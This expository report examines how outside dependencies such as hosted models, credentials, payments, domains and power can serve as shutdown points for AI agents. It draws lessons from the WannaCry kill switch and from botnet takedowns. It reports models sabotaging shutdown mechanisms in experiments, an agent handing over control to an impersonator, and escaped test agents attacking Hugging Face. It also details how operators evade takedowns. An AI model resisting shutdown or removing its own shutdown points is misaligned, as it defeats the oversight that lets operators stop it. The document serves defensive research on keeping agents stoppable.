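# Keeping External Dependencies as Shutdown Points for Self-Sufficient AI Agents

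## How outside dependencies make software stoppable

An external dependency is something that a program needs to keep running and that another party controls. A weather app depends on the company that supplies its forecasts, and a website depends on the firm that rents it a server. Some dependencies are also shutdown points, meaning that the party in control can halt the program by withdrawing or changing what it needs. Police forces, software companies and lone researchers have long stopped malicious programs by taking over the internet addresses and servers those programs relied on. Similar methods might work on AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Most agents rely on several outside suppliers today, but they may come to need fewer.

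### What an agent consists of

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools, interact with its environment and pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". At its centre is a model, usually a large language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns input text into output text. It does nothing between requests and keeps no record of previous ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) formally describes an agent as this stateless model plus a persistent program around it, often called the scaffold. The scaffold holds the standing instructions, the memory, the tools and the logic that picks the next step.

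Agents also hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts elsewhere. *MalTool* (2026), a study of attacks on agents through malicious tools, lists credentials among the parts of an agent that persist between tasks, along with the model, the memory and a store of reference material. Apart from the model, these parts are often ordinary files on the device.

The split between model and program affects how an agent can be stopped. A model asked to send an email only produces a request. The program acts on that request and sends the email from an account it holds. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, concludes that because the program is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces.

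### What an agent draws on from outside

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and different parties typically control them. Payments and domain names are also shutdown points. A rented server is shut off when nobody pays for it, and a program that gets its instructions from a single domain stops receiving them when someone else takes control of that domain.

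| Dependency | Who controls it | What withdrawing it does | What removes it as a shutdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs the model | The program gets no new output, though steps already under way may finish | A second provider, or an open-weight model on the owner's machine |
| Computing power | A cloud company, or whoever owns the machine | The program stops until someone starts it elsewhere | Hardware that no outside party can switch off |
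| Accounts and credentials | The service behind the account, or the business that deployed the agent | The agent loses whatever the account opened | Tasks that need no outside account, or a substitute service |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and payment firms | Rented services lapse as bills go unpaid | Equipment already paid for, or another payer |
| Network access and domain names | Internet providers, and the registrars and registries that sell and record names | The agent loses contact with its hosted model, its tools or its controller | Work that needs no connection, or more than one route |
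| Electricity | The utility or the data centre | The machine goes dark, possibly with its logs | On-site backup power, while it lasts |

The electricity grid is a weaker shutdown point than one might expect. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The authorities would also need to know which building to cut off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but that a system that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop. The two assessments are compatible, because a data centre's operator can switch off the machines directly, while a utility can cut only the grid supply.

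The same 2025 paper proposes strict identity checks for users of cloud companies, online financial services and online work platforms, where an AI system outside anyone's control might look for computers or money. Such checks make existing dependencies more useful as shutdown points, because a supplier can only cut off a customer it can identify.

Withdrawing one dependency seldom ends everything an agent has started. If the model's provider stops answering, the program keeps running with its earlier instructions, and if the deployer blocks one tool, the program may try another. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, adds that work an agent has already delegated to a second agent or scheduled for later may also continue, and warns that a halt could trigger further activity. Stopping an agent means ending its ability to act further. It does not undo a message already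 sent or a payment already made, and repairing those effects is separate work.

### Hosted models and models on one's own machine

Of these dependencies, the hosted model currently lets outsiders stop the most agents, because few companies supply one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all ran on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a potential single point of failure, exposed to outages and price changes. The same concentration helps anyone who wants agents to be stoppable, since three companies hold a shutdown point over most of the market.

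Such a withdrawal happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone; access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Until its own access returned, a business could not run an agent on either model, but it could switch to a different one. A dependency works as a shutdown point only while the program has no available substitute. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose among providers, so losing one model would interrupt these agents but not shut them down.

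Open-weight models can remove an agent's dependence on a model provider, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer. Consider two versions of an agent that answers a small shop's email. The first sends every message to a hosted model, so the provider can stop the agent within seconds by suspending the shop's key or by changing or retiring the model. The second runs an open-weight model on a computer in the back room, where no model provider can stop it. This removes a large dependency, but the agent still needs the mail account, the internet line and the electricity, and the shopkeeper can still unplug the computer.

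Bengio and colleagues write that released model weights "cannot be recalled", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines keep working, and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix. An agent without a provider can still run on a capable model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

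A self-sufficient agent could keep running without resources from its operator or from any one provider. The back-room agent is far from self-sufficient, since the shopkeeper supplies its computer, power and accounts.

### Three ways to stop a running system

The simplest way to stop a program is to send it a stop command. Most software obeys because its developers wrote that command and nothing in the code competes with it. AI agents are less dependable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs for certain models, even under explicit instructions to allow shutdown. The set-ups were contrived, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying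 anyone who plausibly asks, which makes them as easy to hijack as to halt. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

The operator can also halt the program from outside, by ending the process or turning off the machine. This requires a working control and someone willing to use it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop function for 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

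An operator must also notice that something is wrong. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems over the internet. Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it, but did not know who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI needed four more days to work out that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

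The last way to stop a program is for a third party to withdraw something it needs. For example, a cloud company can close an account or a registry can reassign a domain name, and the program halts. Of the three ways, only this one still works when neither the program nor its operator will cooperate, or when nobody can find the operator. Hugging Face's defence also needed no help from OpenAI or the agents, but it only shut the agents out of one victim's systems and didn't take away anything they needed to run.

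Withdrawal works only if the third party learns of the problem, connects it to a particular account or machine, and is willing to act. If several firms each supply part of what the software depends on, they have to act together.

### Dependencies that defenders found, and dependencies built in on purpose

Defenders discovered some shutdown points only by looking for them. A malicious program's developers needed an address or a server for their own reasons, or left a check in the code, and a defender noticed that taking it over would stop the program. The famous case is the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, whose spread a researcher curbed by registering one domain name. This sort of shutdown point takes no advance effort, but it depends on luck, and the developers can remove it from the next version once they see how the last one was stopped.

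Builders can instead keep an agent stoppable by deliberately adding a dependency or keeping one they could have removed. Such a dependency is a tether. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, already sells one called the "Agent Kill Switch". It lets an operator halt anything from a single request to all of a company's agents, and it blocks the credentials they need. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building a tether into hardware, with AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

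A licence that needs periodic renewal is an example of a lease, a permission that lapses after a set time unless an outside party renews it. Perez observes that a lease reverses the usual default, in which a system runs until someone orders it to stop. Under a lease, the system stops unless someone agrees to let it continue, so much depends on who renews the lease and what evidence they see.

Whether an outside dependency can stop a program also depends on what the program does when it cannot reach the outside party. A shop's card terminal, for example, normally asks the bank to approve each payment. When the line is down, some terminals fail closed, meaning they refuse every card. Others fail open, meaning they accept the payment and settle with the bank later. The shopkeeper loses sales if the terminal fails closed and risks bad payments if it fails open, and both settings have sensible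 uses.

A tether can stop an agent only if the agent fails closed, halting when its permission check goes unanswered. An agent that fails open treats the missing answer as a bad connection and continues. The drawback of failing closed is that the agent also stops for every ordinary network fault. Industrial engineers have faced this trade-off for decades. Perez notes that chemical plants are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state, and that designers must plan the order of steps beforehand because an abrupt halt can itself cause a release. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records would pose a milder version of the same problem.

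Tethers require somebody to want them, and engineering can't remove that weakness. A careful company can tether its own agents, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model has no reason to. Defenders must then again look for whatever the criminal's program happens to need.

### What botnets can contribute

Botnets provide the longest record of stopping software against its makers' wishes. A botnet is a set of infected computers that take orders from a common controller, usually through a command-and-control server. Defenders who gain control of the server's address can direct the infected computers to a sinkhole, which is the defenders' own server that receives the traffic meant for the controller. A takedown is a coordinated operation that seizes, redirects or disables what a botnet depends on. A kill switch is any condition or command that makes a program stop, though newspapers use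 the term more broadly.

Conficker, a worm that spread from November 2008, shows how much work it can take to stop software through its outside dependencies. Infected machines looked for instructions at domain names, so containing the worm took antivirus companies, registries, registrars and internet service providers. The body that coordinates the world's domain names convened them, but one participant, whom Perez quotes from a later review, said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

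The comparison with AI agents holds only up to a point. When a botnet of that era lost its server, the infected machines could try only the alternatives already written into their code, and a person had to supply anything new. A capable agent might look for a replacement itself. But it also needs far more computing power than a worm does, so it may depend on more suppliers that can cut it off. Which of these differences matters more is an empirical question. So is whether enough shutdown points will remain to stop agents as they come to need less from any one outside party, and whether a dependency can still serve as a shutdown point when the agent or the person running it wants to remove it.

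## The WannaCry kill switch and other malware with an off switch

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to restore them, in this case $300 in bitcoin. It was also a worm, so it could copy itself between machines without anyone opening an attachment. According to Peter Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, it got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher held the worm back by registering a single domain name, without knowing that this would be the effect.

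### How Hutchins found the switch

Marcus Hutchins worked from his home in Britain for Kryptos Logic, a Los Angeles security company. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he described, as MalwareTech (2017), the routine that led him to register the domain. He looked for unregistered domains that malware tried to contact, registered them, and pointed them at a sinkhole. The incoming traffic showed how many machines the malware had infected and where they were, so that the authorities could warn the victims. He then studied the code for a weakness that would let him take control of the malware or stop it spreading. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

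At about 2:30 pm, Hutchins saw reports of infected hospitals across Britain and ran a copy of the worm on a test machine. It tried to reach an unregistered domain, so he bought the name, for $10.69 according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. Kryptos Logic's chief executive, Salim Neino, told the US Congress that the company identified the worm's domain check at about 10 am Eastern time, or 3 pm in Britain (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). Records of internet lookups suggest that the worm had been spreading for about six hours by then.

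Nobody understood at first what the registration had done. An analyst at another company asked for Hutchins's copy of the worm and could not get it to run. Hutchins was too busy to find out why, because the connections were close to overloading his sinkhole. At 6:23 pm he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains, as some malware does. The colleague reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption, but a researcher at the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins then tested the worm himself and found that it did nothing when it could reach the domain but encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection.

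Hutchins had therefore stopped the worm hours before he knew it. Zack Whittaker reported in TechCrunch in 2019 that Hutchins and the colleague, Jamie Hankins, debated whether to keep the domain up. Hankins said they took 45 minutes to read a short piece of code that would normally have been easy. If they had misread it, they might have taken the domain down and restarted the outbreak.

### The damage in the first hours

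The best official figures come from Britain's National Audit Office, whose *Investigation* (2017) put the worldwide total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, often because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

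NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at around 19,494. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. When the auditors published their report, the Department of Health did not know how much the disruption had cost.

The auditors reported some evidence of how much the domain helped. Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions early in the day, before the switch was active. Another 21 trusts had systems that tried to contact the domain, but none lost access to a device. NHS England could not tell which of them may have caught the worm after Hutchins registered the domain, and so escaped encryption, and which may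 only have looked up the domain as part of their security work.

Kryptos Logic considered the figure of 200,000 computers far too low. Neino told Congress that the worm may have affected one to two million systems before the registration. *WannaCry* (2017), which Kryptos Logic published two weeks after the outbreak, had estimated that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration and reached two to three million afterwards without damaging them. The company could not count machines directly because its sinkhole recorded connections. A single internet address can represent a whole office, and one infected computer connects again every time it restarts.

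### A switch that needs an answer

When WannaCry started on a new machine, it tried to contact the domain. If the connection succeeded, the program exited. Otherwise, it installed itself, encrypted the files and attacked other computers.

Infected machines contact an ordinary command-and-control server repeatedly to get orders. WannaCry checked the domain only when it started, and Hutchins could not send it instructions. Copies already running when he registered the domain could keep attacking other machines until a restart or a built-in 24-hour limit. But each new copy checked the domain, got a response and quit.

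WannaCry therefore failed open, treating silence as permission to continue, whereas a program on a lease needs the answer in order to keep going.

| What happens outside | WannaCry | A program that runs on a lease |
|---|---|---|
| The outside party answers | It exits | It continues until the next renewal is due |
| The outside party's server goes down | It spreads and encrypts files | It stops when its permission lapses |
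| A firewall blocks the connection | It spreads and encrypts files | It stops when its permission lapses |
| An impostor answers | It exits | It continues, if it accepts the impostor's answer as genuine |

This design made it dangerous to block the domain, as network administrators normally do with any domain linked to malware. DomainTools' *WannaCry* (2017) called it an exception that administrators should want their machines to reach. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *WannaCry Malware Attack and Recommended Actions from Microsoft*, published by Bangladesh's government response team, warned that a block by a company or an internet provider would let the worm go on spreading and encrypting. Johannes Ullrich's *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* (2017), written for the SANS Technology Institute, likewise advised organisations to make sure that their machines could reach the site directly or, failing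 that, to set up an internal server that would answer in its place.

One of Ullrich's readers reported that his internet provider had cut off his connection because his browser had looked up the kill-switch domain. An infected computer on that connection would have lost its protection. Kryptos Logic suspected that some providers and firewall operators had blocked the domain for a time without realising the danger.

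### Why the check was there

Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained the check. The US government blamed North Korea in December 2017, but that did not explain the check. One theory is that its creators wanted a way to halt the worm if they lost control of it. The other, which Hutchins came to favour, is that they were trying to detect a sandbox, a sealed test environment where researchers run suspicious programs.

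Some sandboxes answer requests for every web address, even ones that do not exist, so that malware will run as if it were online. Malware can detect this by requesting an unregistered domain. If it gets an answer, it is probably in a sandbox, and it can exit before anyone sees what it does. Hutchins pointed to older malware called Necurs, which tried five random domains and quit if they all led to the same IP address. WannaCry used a single fixed domain, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that requested it got the answer that was supposed to come only from a sandbox.

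Mackenzie also thought the sandbox theory more likely, and the position of the check supports it. A program designed to hide from analysts has to run its test before it does anything suspicious, and WannaCry's check came first. Anyone with about ten dollars could use this off switch, and WannaCry's owners would presumably have reserved a deliberate one for themselves.

Martijn Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, accepted neither theory. He argued that malware authors know researchers quickly register such domains, and that there are much better ways both to build an off switch and to detect a sandbox. His objection is reasonable, but he assumes the authors were competent, and the evidence fits a clumsy sandbox test better than a clumsy off switch. He also rejected a rumour that Hutchins had planted the check himself to look like a hero, writing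 that someone was bound to register the domain and Hutchins happened to be first.

### What the domain did not stop

Registering the domain did not recover files the worm had already encrypted. NHS staff had to restore their systems and then enter what they had recorded on paper in the meantime. Mackenzie found that a few victims were still paying the ransom two years later, although the attackers were not monitoring the payments and offered no way to recover the files.

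The kill switch also did not fix the flaw in Windows. Kryptos Logic said the switch had given the world "borrowed time", but many organisations did not use it. The company described one organisation that had no infections in the first three days of the outbreak. A single infection appeared there on 18 May, and a week later the sinkhole had logged close to 150,000 connections from its network. In December, Kryptos Logic's year-end post, also titled *WannaCry* (2017), put the total so far at about 900 million blocked attempts. One cause of the continuing attempts was that companies were setting up new computers from old copies of Windows, which the worm could reach before the updates had finished installing. Hankins told TechCrunch that the domain prevented about 60 million more attempts in June 2019 alone.

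Kryptos Logic suspected that the switch partly caused the delay. An infected machine looks healthy if nothing on it has been encrypted, so its owner has no reason to hurry. In early June 2017 the company logged about 275,000 attempts in two days at a hospital on the US east coast, and Neino thought the hospital very likely still did not know it was infected.

Altered versions of the worm appeared within two days. On 14 May, the researcher Matt Suiche registered a domain used by one of them, and he counted about 10,000 machines in 76 countries contacting it (msuiche, *WannaCry*, 2017). Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced on 15 May that the company had registered another version's domain, and that the domain was receiving about one connection a second. An advisory from CERT-EU, the response team for the European Union's institutions, listed four such domains, all controlled by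 researchers. These versions did not spread far. Kryptos Logic guessed that someone with basic skills had edited the original to change the domain name, and wondered why anyone seeking money or damage would have kept the domain check.

A version with no check was potentially far more dangerous, but DomainTools was almost certainly wrong when it wrote on 17 May that one was "busily encrypting files all over the globe". Suiche had examined what seems to be the only such version then known, a file that someone uploaded to a public malware-scanning site on 14 May. It could spread, but the part that encrypts files was corrupted, and the security company Kaspersky had not seen it on any customer's machine. MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), issued by a US body that shares threat warnings among public agencies, also reported both points.

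That broken file later became the most common form of WannaCry. Mackenzie studied 5.1 million attacks that Sophos had blocked on its customers' computers in the last three months of 2018, and the 14 May file accounted for 29 percent of them. The attacks involved 12,481 different files. He obtained 2,725 of these, which accounted for nearly 98 percent of the attacks. All of them ran regardless of the domain, and all had a corrupted encryption component. He ran the ten most common and a random selection, and none encrypted anything. The broken versions protected some machines, because the working version skips a computer that already has a copy, but Mackenzie warned that any machine in that state is badly out of date and vulnerable to worse attacks.

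Mackenzie saw the original worm only 40 times in those three months, few enough that they could have been researchers running tests. This is consistent with Hankins's 60 million because the two counts measured different things. Sophos counted copies arriving on protected computers, and the versions without a check spread freely, while Kryptos Logic counted the connections that the original worm makes to the domain before it quits. The domain was still restraining the original but had no effect on the altered versions. Those did little damage because whoever first removed the check had also used a damaged file, not because of anything defenders did.

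### Keeping the domain online

Once Hutchins and Hankins understood the switch, they knew the sinkhole had to stay online. If it stopped responding, the worm would start encrypting again. The attacks on it began the next morning. Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, flooded the domain with junk traffic, which the researchers absorbed by automatically adding rented Amazon servers. They had been publicly tracking Mirai, and Hankins thought its operators held a grudge against them. Hutchins also reported an attempt to steal the domain itself, which he traced to someone in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*.

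French police also did some damage by seizing two of the researchers' servers from a data centre, in the belief that the domain was helping WannaCry to spread, TechCrunch reported. The Hacker News (2017) reported that French authorities investigating the outbreak had also seized at least six servers belonging to Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations and that WannaCry used to reach its controllers. The owner of two of them wrote to a Tor Project (2017) mailing list that an infected French company had given the police every unfamiliar address its machines had contacted. The police could have mistaken the researchers' sinkhole for a criminal's server in the same way, since such a list doesn't distinguish between the two.

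Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. Hutchins had wanted to keep control of the domain because its traffic showed him which organisations to warn, but he decided the personal risk was too great. Just after midnight on 16 May, the pair moved the domain to Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of traffic and offered its services free. By mid-2019 the switch had not failed once, even during a Cloudflare outage that June, when Hankins counted 220,000 attempts by the worm to run. Cloudflare still received a few takedown requests each year from people who thought the domain was spreading the worm.

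All this work is necessary because WannaCry runs when it can't reach its server. People then lose their files, whereas the failure of a server behind a lease only leaves users without a program for a while. The defenders therefore have to keep WannaCry's server running for as long as unpatched machines carry the original worm.

### Mozi, where someone sent a stop command

The Mozi botnet infected more than 1.5 million devices from 2019 onward, mostly home routers and cameras, according to The Record. China arrested its creators in 2021, but the botnet kept running until August 2023, when its activity collapsed in India on the 8th and in China on the 16th.

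The security company ESET found the cause in September and described it in *Who killed Mozi?*. Someone had sent the infected devices a command to download and install an update, and had repeated it until it had been sent eight times. The update shut down and replaced the original program, switched off some of the device's services and closed several of its network ports. An ESET researcher described the new program in Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* as a "stripped down" Mozi with the same foothold on the device but none of the networking. The devices still had an unwanted program on them, as WannaCry's victims still had an unpatched flaw, but the program could no longer take part in attacks.

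The sender had signed the update with the correct private key, a secret code that proves where a message comes from. ESET therefore suspected either the botnet's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. Nobody has publicly settled which. Grooten would have expected this sort of switch from competent malware authors, since outsiders who found it could not use it. It also needed no upkeep, because a device that had installed the update stayed quiet whether or not anyone outside was still answering. But a stop command has to arrive, and a device that was out of reach when the sender issued it would have kept running the old program.

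### How far these cases can be taken

WannaCry shows that an outsider with no legal powers can halt a fast-moving worm within hours, for the price of a domain name. One case can't show how often that is possible. The registration that stopped WannaCry became famous, but Hutchins had registered thousands of other domains, and neither he nor his employer published how many of those stopped anything. Hankins told TechCrunch "We're not getting a kill switch this time" when BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit, came to light in 2019.

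The amount of harm averted is also uncertain. Kryptos Logic estimated that without the switch the damage could have reached tens of billions of dollars, but the company was judging its own work, and its count of blocked attempts includes many repeats against the same machines. Some of the attempts the domain blocked would have failed anyway, because other defences were improving at the same time. Microsoft issued an emergency fix for older versions of Windows on the day of the outbreak, and by the Sunday evening 44 percent of England's family doctors' practices had installed the patches they needed.

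Neither case involved an operator who fought back. Kryptos Logic believed that WannaCry's authors had all but abandoned it, and whoever shut down Mozi already held its key. An AI agent would be harder to shut down if the person running it wanted it to survive and could change it after each setback. Such a change can be quick, since people who apparently did not have WannaCry's source code removed the check from copies of it within two days. These two cases don't show what a determined operator does after losing a domain or a server, but botnet operators have been in that position many times.

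## Botnet takedowns and how long their effects lasted

Botnet operators who lose a server or a domain usually try to replace it, and some build botnets that can work without it. The takedowns since 2008 show what happens to a shutdown point when the software's operator wants to remove it. At first, one or two companies could cut off a botnet by themselves. Operators then spread control over more companies and countries, and eventually over the infected machines. Defenders needed more partners, then court orders, and in some cases legal permission to run commands on strangers' computers.

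### Hosting companies and central servers

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large spam botnets. In November 2008, the two providers that connected it to the internet cut it off after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of what it hosted. They needed no court order because McColo was their customer. Spam fell by about two thirds, then returned to its old level as the botnets moved to other hosts (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013, *Beheading Hydras*). If infected machines found their server by its domain name, the operators only had to rent a new server and point the name at it.

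*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Clayton of the email reaching a medium-sized British internet provider. After the shutdown, spam fell sharply there too, but some of the provider's methods for detecting spam worked less well.

Police can also seize a botnet's servers, as they did with Bredolab in October 2010 and Rustock in March 2011. Later in 2011 they seized the servers behind DNSChanger, which had redirected the web traffic of about 300,000 computers. A seizure requires legal authority wherever the servers are located, but it can give investigators evidence about the people who ran them.

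### Domain names

Conficker's creators designed it not to depend on any single domain name. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how each infected machine tried 250 new names a day, spread over eight top-level domains (endings such as .com). The creators could send new orders by registering just one of those names, so defenders had to block all of them every day.

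The Conficker Working Group, the coalition that contained the Conficker worm, formed in late January 2009. Its members worked out in advance which domain names the worm would try, and registered or blocked them before the worm's creators could register them. Registries and registrars had the authority to do this. The group made small errors on two occasions in March, which the creators used to update part of the botnet. The new version tried 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains, and infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another.

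The group still kept up, and cut most of the botnet off from its owners. But in April the machines that had received the new version began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software. Almost a million people bought it, for $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme.

A registrar can also return a seized domain to a botnet's operators. In December 2009, defenders took over the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines. According to Nadji and colleagues, its operators regained control by bribing a registrar. They then used the botnet to flood internet providers with traffic.

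### Peer-to-peer control

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders to one another, so the operator doesn't need a central server. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues write in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) that specialists consider this design among the most resilient to takedown, because any machine can relay the operator's commands.

In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues measured how resilient peer-to-peer botnets were in practice. They examined all eleven that were then active, some with more than a million machines, and tested countermeasures on a limited scale. Every botnet was vulnerable to at least one countermeasure, but the difficulty varied widely. Kelihos was fairly easy to redirect to a sinkhole, and researchers had already done so in September 2011 and March 2012, but a new version appeared each time. Sality was extremely resistant. Several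 botnets also kept central servers, but shutting those down usually achieved little, because the operator could use the peer-to-peer network to direct machines to new ones.

A botnet's design did not fully explain how long it survived. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied, yet they judged it relatively simple to sinkhole in principle.

They concluded that the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, would be one of the hard cases, because defenders would have to disrupt the peer-to-peer network and simultaneously get several domain registries to block a backup route. The June 2014 operation against this botnet, known as Gameover Zeus, did both. The FBI obtained court orders in the United States and worked with foreign police, domain registries, security companies and academic researchers. US officials estimated that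 the botnet contained between 500,000 and a million computers. Prosecutors charged its alleged leader, a Russian named Evgeniy Bogachev, but he remained free.

A new version of the malware appeared within weeks, without the peer-to-peer network. Asghari and colleagues, writing the following year, called the sinkholing "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. However, the previously infected machines were still connecting to the defenders' sinkhole, which recorded close to 1.9 million IP addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014.

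### Police commands on infected machines

A sinkhole leaves the malware on infected computers. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues discussed removing it remotely. Most specialists then considered this unethical because a mistake could damage the computers of people who had not consented. Rossow and colleagues also noted that many botnets accepted only commands with the operator's digital signature, but that police might seize the equipment that produced those commands.

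In 2011 the FBI got a court's permission to use its own servers to reply to computers infected with Coreflood and tell the malware to stop running. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. German police then sent those computers an update that made Emotet delete itself on 25 April. Emotet returned that November, rebuilt using computers that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled.

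In August 2023, under warrants from a US court, the FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to send infected machines a command to download an uninstaller. It had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The uninstaller removed Qakbot but not any other malware that had arrived with it, and the FBI announced no arrests. By December, Microsoft had spotted new emails spreading Qakbot. In May 2025, US prosecutors charged the man they believe led the group and alleged that he had carried on after the takedown by using other ways into companies' networks.

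Because these operations removed the malware from infected computers, regaining the server would not restore control of those computers, as it could after a takedown that only cut off the server. The operators could still infect new computers.

### A public blockchain as a fallback

Glupteba's operators used a fallback that no company controlled. Infected computers that lost their server could look up a new one in records on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy and no single party can edit. In December 2021, when about a million Windows computers were infected, Google sued the alleged operators in New York and worked with hosting companies to take their servers offline. The court could order companies to stop serving the botnet, but it could not delete the blockchain records.

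Google later said that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 percent. The security company Nozomi Networks then found a new campaign that had begun in June 2022, six months after the lawsuit. Even with the fallback, Glupteba was not self-sufficient, because the ledger only gave infected machines the address of a server, and somebody still had to host it. The entries were also public, and Nozomi used them to trace the servers. Defenders could no longer cut the botnet off permanently and had to find and remove each new server.

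### How much of a botnet a takedown reaches

Takedowns can fail because defenders miss part of what the botnet depends on. Nadji and colleagues tested this on three takedowns that Microsoft led in 2011 and 2012. They searched a large North American internet provider's records for domain names that had pointed to the same servers as the names in the court papers. They then compared how often the provider's customers looked up the names in the court papers and the additional names in the fourteen days around the takedown.

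The operation against Kelihos in September 2011 reached nearly all of the domain names known to be linked to the malware. But new versions of Kelihos soon followed, and Nadji and colleagues suspected that a peer-to-peer backup had helped. In the March 2012 operation against a Zeus botnet, Microsoft began redirecting domain names before the date in the court order, redirected some that the order did not list, and disrupted a sinkhole that another defender was already running.

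The third operation, in September 2012, missed the most. Microsoft took over the name server for 3322.org, a domain that the Nitol botnet used. Names with known links to malware drew almost 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft redirected. Microsoft also unintentionally provided reliable service to the malicious names it left alone. Lookups are an imperfect measure because one machine can make many of them and some of the names may have been harmless.

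Nadji and colleagues blamed poor coordination and weak oversight for part of this. Companies had no formal way to tell one another what they were sinkholing, and they obtained their court orders under seal. The researchers proposed a procedure with independent arbitrators, like the one already used to settle trademark disputes over domain names.

Nadji and colleagues were more hopeful about what a thorough takedown could do. They judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active in April 2013 through domain names alone. They based this forecast on the malware's behaviour, and the botnets came from one security company's list, so the share may not hold more widely. Still, it suggests that most operators had kept a shutdown point that Conficker's developers had tried to remove four years earlier. Nadji and colleagues thought the likely reason was convenience, since a botnet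 that relies on domain names is much easier to build and manage than a peer-to-peer one.

### Where the six-week figure comes from

Ife and colleagues write in their review of earlier research that most takedowns have minimal effect after six weeks. The figure comes from *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, a 2015 study of spam by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues. Its data came from a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used, so anything sent there was junk. Over ten years the trap received 127 billion messages, which Edwards and colleagues traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

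For each provider, the researchers calculated the number of addresses sending spam per customer. They then built a statistical model that predicted this rate from the previous week's rate and other factors, such as national income. They added twelve takedowns to the model to estimate how much each one changed the worldwide rate. The estimated rate fell in the first week for six takedowns, but over six weeks for only three.

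| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
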